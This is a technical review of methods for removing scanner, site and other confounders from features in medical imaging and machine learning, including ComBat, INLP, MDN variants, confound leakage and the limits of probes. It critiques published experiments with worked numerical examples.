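### ComBat: adjusting the spread as well as the average

ComBat, the site correction that Nieto and colleagues tested, is a form of subtraction that also rescales. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed it in 2007 for gene-expression data. For one feature of one scan, it assumes

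f = a + cβ + γ + δe

c holds the characteristics whose effects the researcher wants to keep, such as age or diagnosis. γ is the site's shift, δ is its scale, and e is the remaining variation. The corrected value is a + cβ + e. ComBat pulls its estimates of γ and δ for each site towards their average across features, which makes them more stable when a site has few scans. In the earlier example, the residuals were −1, 0, 1 at one site and −3, 0, 3 at another. A linear regression on site leaves these residuals unchanged, but ComBat rescales them to about the same spread.

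Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, applied ComBat to maps of cortical thickness from 2,108 brain scans taken at 58 sites. The share of points in the brain where average thickness differed significantly between scanners fell from 92% to below 0.5%, and the share where the spread differed fell from 52% to below 4%. ComBat was fitted to these same scans, so it should remove nearly all differences in the average. It also left large outliers at a number of points, which Reinhardt and colleagues reduced with a version that accounts for which points are neighbours.

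### Deleting the site from brain-scan embeddings

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, asked where the site information in a pretrained network comes from. In the main test, Rahbar used brain scans of 546 people from six sites and trained linear classifiers to predict the site from a network's features, scoring them from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). With features from the last layers, the score was 0.948 for a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and 0.956 for the same network with random weights. A classifier trained directly on the images, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95.

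In these models, pretraining did not create the site signal, and cleaner pretraining data would probably not remove it. Adjusting for differences in age, sex and diagnosis between the sites left at least 95% of the score, so those differences explained little of the signal.

INLP and ComBat easily removed the signal from the last stage of the network, lowering the score from 0.94 to 0.066 and 0.000, respectively. To see whether this helped, Rahbar trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the remaining site. For predicting sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without correction, 0.626 with INLP and 0.616 with ComBat, but neither gain was statistically significant. For autism, ComBat did better than INLP, and Rahbar attributes this to ComBat preserving information about the diagnosis. But if the correction used diagnoses from the test site, part of that advantage may come from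 the kind of leak that Nieto and colleagues describe.

The outcome was very different for segmentation, in which a network labels every point of the scan with the brain structure it belongs to. Rahbar kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained a decoder on their features from all five stages. At new sites, the decoder's overlap with the reference labels was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the site directions from the last stage barely changed the overlap, but deleting them from all five stages cut it to 0.18. With the same number of random directions deleted instead, the overlap was 0.83. Deleting the site directions reduced overlap most for structures deep in the brain, such as the putamen, where it fell from 0.885 to 0.031.

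Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry site also carry anatomy. The comparison with random directions supports this, but the decoder was trained on uncorrected features and not retrained after the deletion. The experiment therefore shows that this decoder relied on those directions, and one retrained on the corrected features might do better. The correction also had little room to improve performance, because a decoder trained on only two sites already worked well on the others.

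### Scanner shifts in tissue images

If a scanner adds the same vector to every embedding, subtracting each scanner's average removes that vector completely. Microscope images of tissue are a good test case because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several scanners. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of the same tissue from seven scanners. In a two-dimensional plot, the scanners' points formed similarly shaped clouds in different positions, which suggests that each scanner adds a nearly constant offset.

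Filiot and colleagues nevertheless argue for retraining the network itself. They fine-tuned ten pathology networks to depend less on scanner and staining, and compared them with the originals:

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness index, average of ten networks | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks, average of ten networks | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Finding the same tissue on another scanner, one network (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.99 |

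Kömen and colleagues' robustness index measures whether images close together in feature space share a tissue type or only a medical centre. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure accuracy at a new hospital.

Filiot and colleagues base their argument for retraining on the matching task in the last row. In the original network, features that match across scanners appear only in the last few layers, and fine-tuning makes them appear about eight layers earlier. They infer that corrections to the final features can only partly undo the shift. They did not test this inference by running such a correction, and a two-dimensional plot can't show whether the offset is constant in the other dimensions. Subtracting each scanner's average from the original embeddings would have taken little computation and provided an informative comparison.

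Retraining has the clear advantage over subtraction that it can work on images from medical centres that contributed no training data. In one of the fine-tuned networks, images from five Dutch centres that were not used in the fine-tuning stopped clustering by centre and began to cluster by whether they contained cancer. Subtraction cannot correct images from new centres, because a regression on site has no coefficients for them.

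Leaving the large network unchanged and training a small one on top of it takes less compute. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used 323 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices, with one device also used at a second magnification. Their small network learns to move embeddings of the same specimen on different scanners closer together and embeddings of different specimens on the same scanner further apart. It simultaneously learns to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, using a separate set of labeled slides. The small network can represent nonlinear shifts, and it doesn't need a scanner label for new images.

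Every specimen was imaged on every scanner, so scanner and disease are uncorrelated in the paired images, and the correction can't remove disease signal as if it were a scanner effect. On 224 held-out specimens, the variation in predictions between scanners fell by 8% to 69% for the five pretrained networks tested. The AUC for predicting the mutation rose for all five, by 0.011 to 0.034. Carloni and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains, so some may be due to chance. The main experiment used the same scanners for training and testing, but when the team trained with only three of the six scanner types, the variation across all six still fell by 27%.

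## What a linear correction leaves behind or adds

Subtraction and deletion both make the site averages equal, but later layers can still use differences between sites that don't show up in the averages. Subtraction can also add information, because the amount it subtracts from each sample's features depends on that sample's metadata.

### Equal averages, different spreads

A linear regression on site removes nothing from a feature when only its spread differs between sites. Suppose a feature has values −1 and 1 in two scans from site A, and −3 and 3 in two scans from site B. Squaring the feature gives 1 for both scans from site A and 9 for both from site B, which is enough to tell the sites apart.

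A network can get the same result without squaring. A ReLU turns the four values into 0, 1, 0 and 3, and their negatives into 1, 0, 3 and 0. A later layer that adds the two outputs gets 1, 1, 3 and 3, so one hidden layer after the correction is enough to recover the site.

Two features can also reveal the site jointly when neither does alone. Suppose each is −1 or 1 equally often at both sites, but the two are always equal at site A and always opposite at site B. Each feature has the same average and spread at both sites, so neither regression nor ComBat changes them. Their product still identifies the site, because it is 1 at site A and −1 at site B.

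Preprocessing after the regression can cause similar trouble. More and colleagues cite a finding that applying rank-based normalization, which is nonlinear, after the regression can bring the confounder back. They found that it made no difference whether they standardized features before or after the regression, which makes sense because standardizing only shifts and rescales each feature.

### From scores to probabilities

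A classifier for a yes-or-no label usually ends with a sigmoid, a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability can be correlated with the metadata even when the score is not. Suppose the corrected scores are −2, −2 and 4 at site A, and 2, 2 and −4 at site B. Both sets average 0. The probabilities are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.98 at site A, which average 0.41, and 0.88, 0.88 and 0.02 at site B, which average 0.59.

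Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, measured this effect on chest X-rays from the MIMIC dataset. They trained a logistic regression on Google's embeddings to predict pleural effusion, then regressed the predicted probabilities on age, sex and race. The table gives the coefficients, with women and Asian patients as the reference groups.

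| Correction | Age | Male | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.237 | 0.064 | −0.483 | −0.050 |
| Linear | 0.453 | 0.014 | −0.117 | −0.015 |
| Generalized | −0.011 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The linear correction removed about 80% of the age coefficient, and the remainder was still statistically significant. Weber and colleagues had found coefficients of exactly zero after a linear correction, but they checked the scores before applying the sigmoid.

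The generalized correction in the last row acts on the probabilities. Subtracting the metadata part from them directly would make them uncorrelated with the metadata, but some of the results could fall below 0 or above 1. Rügamer and colleagues instead build the requirement into the training of the classifier. With E for the embeddings, y for the labels, w for the classifier's weights and σ for the sigmoid, they solve

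minimize over w: loss(y, σ(Ew)), subject to X̃ᵀσ(Ew) = 0

where X̃ is the metadata table with each column's average subtracted. The condition makes the covariance between the probabilities and every metadata variable zero. This is exactly when a logistic regression of the probabilities on the metadata has coefficients of zero. To solve the problem, they add the squared violation of the condition to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. Gradient steps on w reduce the total, while λ keeps growing for as long as any violation remains.

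The method therefore imposes the near-zero coefficients on its training data, much like the zeros of Weber and colleagues, so these coefficients don't show that the classifier is better. The condition also doesn't depend on the label. When the metadata variable is site, it requires the same average predicted probability at every site, which is demographic parity for averages. If older patients have more effusions, a model that meets the condition has to underestimate their risk on average and overestimate that of younger patients. In this experiment the AUC nevertheless rose by 0.02. Elsewhere the correction slightly reduced performance. For example, accuracy in predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 fell from 85.4% to 83.3% when the researchers corrected for sex and race.

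Rügamer and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence on the metadata may remain. To check for it, they trained random forests, which can represent nonlinear effects, to predict the corrected outputs from the metadata. The metadata had a significant effect in only one of four datasets. But a random forest of this kind predicts averages, so it would miss a difference between groups that have the same average but different spreads, such as −1, 1 and −3, 3.

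For layers inside a network, Rügamer and colleagues return to the linear correction. They present a theorem that correcting the features before a ReLU is enough, provided that the regression used to check for metadata also ends in a ReLU. The theorem is false. Its proof splits the product of two numbers into four products of their positive and negative parts and adds all four, when two should be subtracted. For −1 and 1, the formula gives 1 instead of −1. The four scans are a counterexample to the theorem. With the sites coded 0 and 1, the feature is already orthogonal to site. After the ReLU, its values are 0, 1, 0 and 3, and the best-fitting check model still predicts different values for the two sites, 0 at site A and 1.5 at site B.

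They also tested a correction during training, following MDN's approach, but compared it only with an uncorrected network, not with MDN. The task was to tell handwritten zeros from nines. In the training images every zero was red and every nine was green or blue, while in the test images both digits were green or blue. The uncorrected network got little more than 50% of the test images right, and the corrected one did better. Because colour and digit coincided completely in training, no regression could have separated their effects, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from removing colour.

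### Does stacking layers remove the rest?

Lu and colleagues suggest that stacked MDN layers may gradually remove nonlinear effects. Shah and colleagues claim more strongly that corrections at multiple layers can "effectively remove non-linear confounding".

The four scans show how this can fail. After the ReLU, the values are 0 and 1 at site A and 0 and 3 at site B. A second regression subtracts the site averages of 0.5 and 1.5, which leaves −0.5 and 0.5 at site A and −1.5 and 1.5 at site B. These are half the original values, and each further ReLU and regression halves them again. However many layers follow, the feature stays three times as spread out at site B as at site A, and its dcor² with site stays at 0.28. A real network mixes many features, which might break this pattern but is not guaranteed to.

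The remaining spread can affect decisions. If the original four values were class scores with a cut-off of 2 for a positive result, half the scans from site B would be positive and none from site A, even though the two sites have the same average score.

Vento and colleagues say that extra layers can remove remaining confounding, but the experiments on layer placement give this limited support, since extra layers clearly reduced dcor² only on artificial images with large batches. In their brain-scan network, which has three correction layers, the average correlation between the class scores and age at the largest batch size was still 0.19 with MDN and 0.18 with P-MDN, compared with 0.49 without correction. These are linear correlations, so they don't measure any nonlinear dependence that remains. Some of the remaining correlation may be intended, because the diagnostic groups came from sources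 with different average ages, and a label-adjusted regression preserves differences associated with the diagnosis.

### How subtraction can add information

Residualization computes f − xβ, so each sample's metadata x becomes part of its corrected feature. This usually cancels metadata information already in f, but it can also add some. Suppose a feature can only be 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 at site A and 0.52 at site B. The original value barely predicts the site. Subtracting each site's average leaves −0.50 or 0.50 at site A, and −0.52 or 0.48 at site B. These four values are all different, so a nonlinear model can identify the site of every sample.

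Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, studied this problem in tabular data. To get the strongest possible effect, they used the label itself as the confounder, so removing it perfectly should have made prediction harder. In one example, a small decision tree predicted whether bank customers would open a term deposit, a savings account with a fixed term. Its AUC on test data rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after they regressed the label out of the features, even though the corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. The tree was using tiny differences between the corrected values.

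Removing a confounder can uncover a real signal that it had masked, which could explain an increase like this. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers before the regression, leaving the labels in place. Shuffled features contain no information about the label, yet the tree's AUC rose from 0.48 without the regression to 0.99 with it, so the information must have come from the subtraction.

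They repeated the experiment on ten public datasets. Regressing out the label improved predictions on eight datasets for decision trees, and on seven each for random forests and multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks. Linear models got worse, as expected. They also simulated weaker confounders, whose correlations with the label were between 0.2 and 0.8. On five of the ten datasets, at least one of these confounders caused an apparent leak in random forests.

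They describe two mechanisms, though others may exist. The first is limited precision, as in the example with 0 and 1. In one simulation, they swapped two values of a binary feature that had been perfectly balanced between the two classes. The AUC was 0.52 without regression and 1.00 after it. Rounding can have the same effect, so ages in whole years and questionnaire scores are at risk.

The second mechanism involves features whose distributions have different shapes. Suppose a feature is 0 or 4 equally often at site A and always 4 at site B. Before correction, a value of 4 could come from either site. Subtracting the site averages, 2 and 4, leaves −2 or 2 at site A and 0 at site B, so every value now identifies the site. Small leaks of this kind can add up over many features. After regression, a random forest could explain 23% of the target's variance from 100 skewed features that originally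 had no relation to the target, but none from 100 normally distributed features.

Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 features of recorded speech to identify attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91, and the AUC still reached 0.84 when the features were shuffled. The depression score had a correlation of 0.61 with ADHD, so the apparently better classifier may have been detecting depression. Fitting the regression only on healthy people, which can help when a disease changes the effect of age, didn't prevent metadata from leaking into the features, and the AUC with shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

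Hamdan and colleagues recommend the following steps to anyone who combines confound regression with a nonlinear model:

1. Measure how strongly the confounder is related to the label and to each feature. A strong link to the label increases the danger.
2. Compare performance with and without the regression, and investigate any improvement.
3. Repeat the analysis with shuffled features. Performance above chance points to leakage.
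4. If leakage seems likely, consider another way to control for the confounder, such as stratification or adversarial training, which have problems of their own.

The shuffling check can miss a leak that depends on the joint distribution of the feature and the confounder, because shuffling destroys that relationship. In one simulation, the regression increased the explained variance from 29% to 42% purely through leakage, but the explained variance stayed at zero when the researchers shuffled the features. The increase reappeared when they shuffled only among samples with the same confounder value. They know of no test that can rule out leakage. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) likewise treats a positive result only as a sign that leakage is possible on the dataset.

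### Leakage inside a network

Hamdan and colleagues corrected fixed features before training a model on them. An MDN layer corrects features that are still changing, but the layers after it are nonlinear, like the multilayer perceptrons in their study. The MDN layer also gives the network direct access to each sample's metadata, which an ordinary image classifier never receives. At test time the layer uses the metadata but not the label, so a leak could reveal a patient's site or age but not the diagnosis. If site predicts diagnosis, leaked site information would be enough to create a shortcut.

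Network features are usually continuous, so they are less likely to leak metadata through limited precision. ReLU outputs are an exception because many are exactly zero. If MDN follows a ReLU, as in the brain-scan network of Vento and colleagues, subtracting xβ turns every zero into −xβ. If the age coefficient is 0.01, a 50-year-old's zero becomes −0.5 and a 70-year-old's becomes −0.7, so later layers may be able to infer age from these values. Training could make such leaks worse, because earlier layers can learn to produce features that leak whenever this reduces the prediction loss.

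The papers on MDN, P-MDN and R-MDN don't appear to include a shuffling check, but some of their results show that a correction can increase the dependence on metadata. Shah and colleagues classified 10,686 children by sex from brain scans, with pubertal stage as the metadata and batches of 128. With MDN after every layer but the last, dcor² rose from 0.013 to 0.033 among boys and from 0.022 to 0.062 among girls. Accuracy also rose, from 86.9% to 87.6%, though the gain was no larger than the variation between test folds. Leakage could explain these results, but so could poor coefficients from small batches. R-MDN lowered dcor² to about 0.01 in both groups. On skin lesions, a single P-MDN layer raised dcor² for age from 0.086 to 0.260.

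A shuffling check for a whole network could work as follows:

1. Shuffle the images among the samples, leaving the metadata and labels in place. Do this separately for the training and test data.
2. Train the network with the correction layer as usual.
3. Test it with the stored coefficients and each test sample's own metadata.
4. Train and test the same network without the layer, which should do no better than chance.
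5. Repeat with several random shuffles.

If the network with the layer does better than chance, the information must come from metadata that passed through the layer. The check works only if the metadata are correlated with the label, because leaked metadata can't otherwise improve the predictions. Retraining from scratch matters because it lets the earlier layers learn to exploit a leak.

A second version would shuffle images only within each site, to catch leaks that depend on how features are distributed at each site. The network without the layer could then beat chance by recognizing the site, so a leak would appear as a further improvement in the predictions when the layer is added.

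### Why probes can mislead

Researchers often check a correction by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the metadata from the features. A linear probe misses differences in spread, so the metadata may remain even when the probe fails to predict them. A successful probe can also mislead, because it may use features of the main task even when the metadata's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

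A probe trained to predict the site can give weight to a disease feature even when a site feature alone separates the sites perfectly. Suppose each scan has one feature that depends on the site and one that depends on the disease. Two scans from site B have the values (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two scans from site A have the values (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The site feature alone separates the sites with a margin of 1, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest scan. A probe that adds the two features also separates them, with a margin of about 1.41. Common training methods favour the wider margin, so they give weight to both features.

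This is a serious problem for methods such as INLP that delete whatever the probe uses. Deleting the direction of the wider-margin probe changes the four scans to (0, 0), (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2). This removes the disease information from two scans and leaves the site identifiable in the other two.

Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in networks for text. They started with classifiers trained so that they didn't use the unwanted information. A good removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the unwanted information was the presence of words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever those words were correlated with the label. Stopping early wasn't safe either, because in an artificial task, a classifier depended more on the unwanted information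 when its accuracy began to drop than it had before the removal.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns features that keep a probe from predicting the metadata, had a related problem. If the metadata and the label agree in 80% of samples, features that predict the label perfectly let a probe reach 80% accuracy even if they contain no other information about the metadata. But features that do contain other metadata information can give the same accuracy, so the score doesn't show whether training removed it.

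MDN doesn't use a probe to decide what to subtract, so INLP's failures don't carry over to it directly. They still matter for evaluating MDN, which is better checked with probes trained separately within each label, including nonlinear ones. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) runs both checks on edited features and reports that a low linear-probe score on all samples doesn't imply a low score within each label.

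Even a perfect probe would measure only what the features contain. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a score based on the classifier's own predictions. It uses the samples that go against the usual link, such as healthy patients at a hospital where most patients are sick:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the tested model) / (accuracy of a clean model)|

Both accuracies are for those samples only. The clean model is trained on data with a single metadata value, for example from one hospital, so that it can't learn the shortcut. If the clean model is right on 80% of the samples and the corrected network on 60%, the score is 0.25.

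## Does it improve predictions on new data?

A correction can remove metadata from the features without improving predictions. Researchers have offered three kinds of evidence that it helps on new data, some much stronger than others.

The weakest evidence of better predictions on new data is a lower dcor² between features and metadata on test data that resemble the training data. It confirms that the layer removes metadata, but the network may never have used that information, or may have lost signs of disease along with it. Accuracy on the same test data can't distinguish these possibilities, because a shortcut still works there. If the corrected network scores two points lower, it may have lost a shortcut, real signal or both.

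A test is more informative when the link between the metadata and the label differs from the one in the training data, because accuracy should then drop if the predictions rely on the metadata. For a hospital that wants to use the model, the most relevant test uses data from a site that contributed nothing to training. This comes closest to actual use, but a poor result is hard to trace to one cause because the scanner and the patients are both new, and the share of patients who are sick is often different too.

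### Recognizing actions in video

Lu and colleagues trained networks to recognize human actions in 481,000 video clips and tested them on another 31,000. Clips of the same action tend to share a setting, so a network may recognize swimming from the pool and ignore the movement. They added one MDN layer just before the output, with scene type as its metadata. The table reports mean average precision, which reaches 100% when the network ranks every clip that shows an action above every clip that doesn't.

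| Network | dcor² with scene | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 0.307 | 42.4% |
| Batch normalization | 0.335 | 39.7% |
| MDN | 0.182 | 40.3% |

MDN reduced the dependence on scene by about 40% and lowered precision by 2.1 points compared with the same network without it. Lu and colleagues suggest that precision may have fallen because the network can no longer use the scene as a shortcut, or because it has lost useful parts of the features, but they don't settle which. Their test can't distinguish the two, because the test clips come from the same collection as the training clips and still show actions in their usual places, such as swimmers in pools. Clips of familiar actions in unusual places would provide a changed-link test. MDN would have shown a benefit if it had improved precision on these clips, even with a two-point loss on ordinary ones.

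The correction was also rough because, with 50 scene columns and batches of 256 clips, many scenes appear only a few times in a batch. Lu and colleagues expect larger batches to give better coefficients.

### Brain scans from three studies

The same researchers sorted brain scans into four groups: healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment, people with HIV, and people with HIV-associated neurocognitive disorder, who have both the infection and impaired cognition. The metadata was the source of each scan: the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the research institute SRI International, or the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public study. UCSF had all four groups, but ADNI had nobody with HIV and SRI had nobody with cognitive impairment, so a network could narrow down the diagnosis by identifying a scan's source.

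Lu and colleagues trained networks on all three sources and tested them on UCSF participants who were not in the training folds. Everyone in the test came from one source, so the networks could not use the source to tell participants apart. In this respect, the test is stricter than one on mixed data. But the networks had trained on other UCSF participants, so the test doesn't measure performance at an unseen site. The table gives the percentage of each group that the networks classified correctly.

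| Group | Baseline | Batch normalization | Group normalization | MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.3 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 41.7 |
| Cognitive impairment | 37.8 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 73.7 |
| HIV | 63.0 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 32.4 |
| HIV-associated disorder | 42.1 | 55.9 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 37.8 | 45.6 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

MDN had a dcor² with the source of 0.06, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 for the other methods. Its balanced accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than group normalization's. With groups of this size, balanced accuracy has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Lu and colleagues also trained until accuracy on the test folds levelled off, so the stopping point depended partly on the test data.

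The changes within the groups are much larger. Compared with batch normalization, MDN did better on both groups without HIV and worse on both groups with it. Of the 37 UCSF participants who had HIV without cognitive impairment, MDN identified 12 and batch normalization identified 23. A network that simply predicted HIV less often would show the same pattern. Moving the cut-off for HIV in the other networks might have had a similar effect.

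Vento and colleagues tested P-MDN on scans from the same three studies, with age and sex as additional metadata. They list 545 people with mild cognitive impairment, including 148 at UCSF, whereas Lu and colleagues list 732, including 335 at UCSF. The other groups are the same size in both papers, and neither paper explains the difference. The papers also use different networks, so accuracies can be compared only within each paper.

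The next table shows the average accuracy over the four groups and, in brackets, the dcor² between the class scores and the source. The adversarial network was trained against an extra component for predicting the metadata.

| Batch size | Uncorrected | Adversarial | MDN | P-MDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.8% (0.388) | 26.5% (0.086) | 41.2% (0.132) | 51.3% (0.155) |
| 80 | 49.7% (0.402) | 25.8% (0.127) | 41.2% (0.126) | 50.7% (0.172) |
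| 160 | 45.0% (0.431) | 26.8% (0.166) | 45.6% (0.160) | 50.7% (0.149) |
| 240 | 43.5% (0.456) | 27.8% (0.110) | 46.2% (0.137) | 51.9% (0.158) |

P-MDN was the most accurate at every batch size, although it led the uncorrected network by only one point at a batch size of 80. MDN was less accurate than the uncorrected network at the two smallest batch sizes. P-MDN's advantage over MDN doesn't seem to come from removing more of the source's effect, because P-MDN's scores depended more on the source than MDN's did at three of the four batch sizes. The extra normalization layers in the P-MDN network may have helped.

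The accuracies appear to cover people from all three studies, since the dependence on source would otherwise be meaningless. On such a mixed test, the source is a very strong cue to diagnosis. A rule could ignore the scan and assign everyone from ADNI to cognitive impairment, everyone from SRI to HIV and everyone from UCSF to the HIV-associated disorder. It would correctly classify 73% of people with cognitive impairment, 67% of those with HIV, 100% of those with the HIV-associated disorder and none of the healthy people, an average of 60% across the four groups. Every network in the table scored lower, so we can't tell from these accuracies how much the networks learned about the brain.

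The adversarial network is a weak baseline. Its score is close to the 25% that assigning everyone to one group would achieve, so it had learned almost nothing about the diagnosis. Vento and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the need for a separate adversarial component for each metadata variable. Adversarial training can work better with a single confounder, as in Zhao and colleagues' HIV experiment.

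### Fading out the confounder

Shah and colleagues designed R-MDN for continual learning, in which a network trains on data that arrive in stages. They first tested it on artificial images of blurred spots, like those in the earlier comparison of the three layers, but with five stages. In the hardest version, the true cue and the metadata both start between 3 and 5 in group 1 and between 4 and 6 in group 2. At each new stage, the two groups' ranges move 0.25 closer together for the true cue and 0.25 further apart for the metadata. By the fifth stage, the true cue has the same range in both groups and is useless, while the metadata separate the groups perfectly.

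A network that uses only the true cue can therefore reach at most 75% at the first stage and 50% at the last. One that used both cues fully would exceed these ceilings by 30 percentage points on average. After all five stages, the uncorrected network was 28 points away from the ceilings, P-MDN was 5 and R-MDN was 2. BR-Net, the adversarial method of Adeli and colleagues, was 7 points away, and a separate MDN network trained at each stage was 13.

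Shah and colleagues then ran a changed-link test, in which they gradually dimmed the confounding spot in the test images until it disappeared. Without the spot, a network can't use it to infer the group. The uncorrected network's accuracy fell sharply as the spot faded. BR-Net and P-MDN stayed accurate at first but failed once the spot had disappeared, while R-MDN's accuracy stayed level. This is the clearest evidence in the three papers that a regression layer can change what the predictions depend on.

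It is also an easy case for the layer, because the confounder is one spot in a fixed place and the metadata record its exact brightness. If a test image lost its spot but kept the recorded brightness, a layer with a nonzero coefficient would subtract an effect that is no longer there. Accuracy stayed level, so either Shah and colleagues also lowered the recorded brightness as the spot faded, or the earlier layers had stopped encoding the spot.

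A second set of artificial images more closely resembles the problem of a new scanner. The confounding spot moves to a new position at each of four stages, while the true cue stays in place and always allows 75% accuracy. Over all stages, R-MDN's final accuracy was 4.6 points away from 75%, compared with 12.4 for the uncorrected network. But when Shah and colleagues tested each network on the next stage before training on it, R-MDN was 23.8 points away and the uncorrected network was 25.0. Both cues together allow at most 87.5%, so the uncorrected network's accuracy must have been 50%, the same as guessing. R-MDN did barely better than guessing when the confounder appeared in an unfamiliar place.

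### Skin lesions and Alzheimer's disease

For the skin-lesion experiment, Shah and colleagues divided their photographs into five stages with different mixes of ages. Half the images in the first stage showed people under 20, and half of those in the last showed people aged 60 or over. Forward transfer, in the last column, measures how well a network does on each stage before training on it. Learning without Forgetting is a general continual-learning method that does not use metadata.

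| Method | Final accuracy | dcor² with age | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 71.0% | 0.086 | 0.51 |
| BR-Net | 72.5% | 0.054 | 0.56 |
| P-MDN | 67.5% | 0.260 | 0.44 |
| R-MDN, last layer only | 69.2% | 0.048 | 0.40 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 73.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Learning without Forgetting and R-MDN | 71.9% | 0.035 | 0.44 |

R-MDN reduced the dependence on age (measured by dcor²) but did worse on new stages, both alone and combined with Learning without Forgetting. The size of the drop is uncertain because R-MDN's forward transfer varied widely between stages (standard deviation 0.16), but there is no sign of an improvement. Learning without Forgetting alone reduced dcor² almost as much as R-MDN did and had higher accuracy.

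Shah and colleagues emphasize backward transfer, the change in accuracy on earlier stages after the network has trained on later ones. R-MDN gained 12 points and the uncorrected network gained 3, but R-MDN gained more because it started lower. Its final accuracy was 69%, so it had scored only about 57% on those stages just after training on them, against about 68% for the uncorrected network. They also write that BR-Net "catastrophically forgets past information", yet its backward transfer was only −2 points, and it finished with a higher accuracy across the stages than R-MDN.

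The drop in forward transfer could come from losing age as a cue, so it doesn't prove that R-MDN damaged what the network learned about the lesions. The mix of ages changes between stages of the experiment, but the link between age and diagnosis stays the same. Melanoma occurs mostly in older people at every stage, so removing age makes predictions worse. The result might have been different if the link had changed too.

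The Alzheimer's experiment used 3,880 scans from 573 people in the ADNI study, with age and sex as the metadata and the year of the scan as the stage. R-MDN lowered the average dcor² from 0.25 to 0.09 in people with Alzheimer's disease and from 0.20 to 0.05 in healthy people. P-MDN did about as well in healthy people (0.08) but only reached 0.24 in people with the disease. The uncorrected network and P-MDN were slightly more accurate on average than R-MDN, which Shah and colleagues attribute to shortcut learning. As evidence, they cite a test in which the networks were trained only on scans up to 2010. The accuracy of the uncorrected network and P-MDN fell from year to year, while R-MDN did significantly better on later years.

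The mix of patients offers another explanation for the fall. These shares follow from the numbers of scans in the paper:

| Year of scan | Scans | Healthy | Mild cognitive impairment | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 357 | 43% | 56% | 2% |
| 2011 | 767 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,382 | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| 2013 | 785 | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| 2014 onwards | 589 | 68% | 25% | 6% |

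The first stage contains only six scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. A network trained on it would learn to predict mostly mild cognitive impairment and hardly ever Alzheimer's, so its accuracy should fall up to 2013 even if it didn't use age or sex. R-MDN's better results on later years are encouraging, but they don't show that avoiding a shortcut caused the improvement. The later data also don't come from a new population, because ADNI scans the same people repeatedly.

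### No independent replication

MDN, P-MDN and R-MDN have no known independent replications. Qingyu Zhao, Kilian Pohl and Ehsan Adeli co-authored all three papers. Shah and colleagues reran MDN and P-MDN, but as baselines for their own method, and the results partly disagree with the earlier papers. Ghahremani and Wachinger at the Technical University of Munich developed RegBN, a related normalization layer for networks that combine several types of data, but it is a different method, so their work doesn't replicate the original experiments.

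### Adversarial removal and reweighting

Adversarial removal has the same aim as MDN but doesn't use a regression formula. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, repeat three steps for each batch of brain scans:

1. Update the main network so that it predicts the person's age better.
2. Hold the features fixed and train a second network, the scanner classifier, to identify the scanner from them.
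3. Hold the scanner classifier fixed and change the features so that it gives every scanner the same probability.

With *N* scanners and predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N, the third step minimizes the confusion loss

−(1/N)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

For two scanners, this loss is 1.20 when the classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.5. The loss doesn't depend on which scanner is correct, so it also penalizes confident wrong predictions, which still contain information about the scanner.

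Unlike MDN, this method needs no metadata for new patients, and it can remove nonlinear traces that the scanner classifier can detect. Both methods can remove real signal when the label and the metadata are correlated. So when two scanners cover different age ranges, Dinsdale and colleagues run the second and third steps only on people whose ages fall in both ranges.

Reweighting changes how much each training sample counts and leaves the features unchanged. In the earlier example with eight scans, site A had three healthy people and one sick person, and site B had the reverse. If the sick person at A and the healthy person at B each count three times, sick people make up half the weight at each site, and the site no longer predicts the label. Reweighting doesn't need metadata at test time either. It can't help if a combination of site and label is missing from the training data, and if a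 combination is rare, training depends heavily on a few people.

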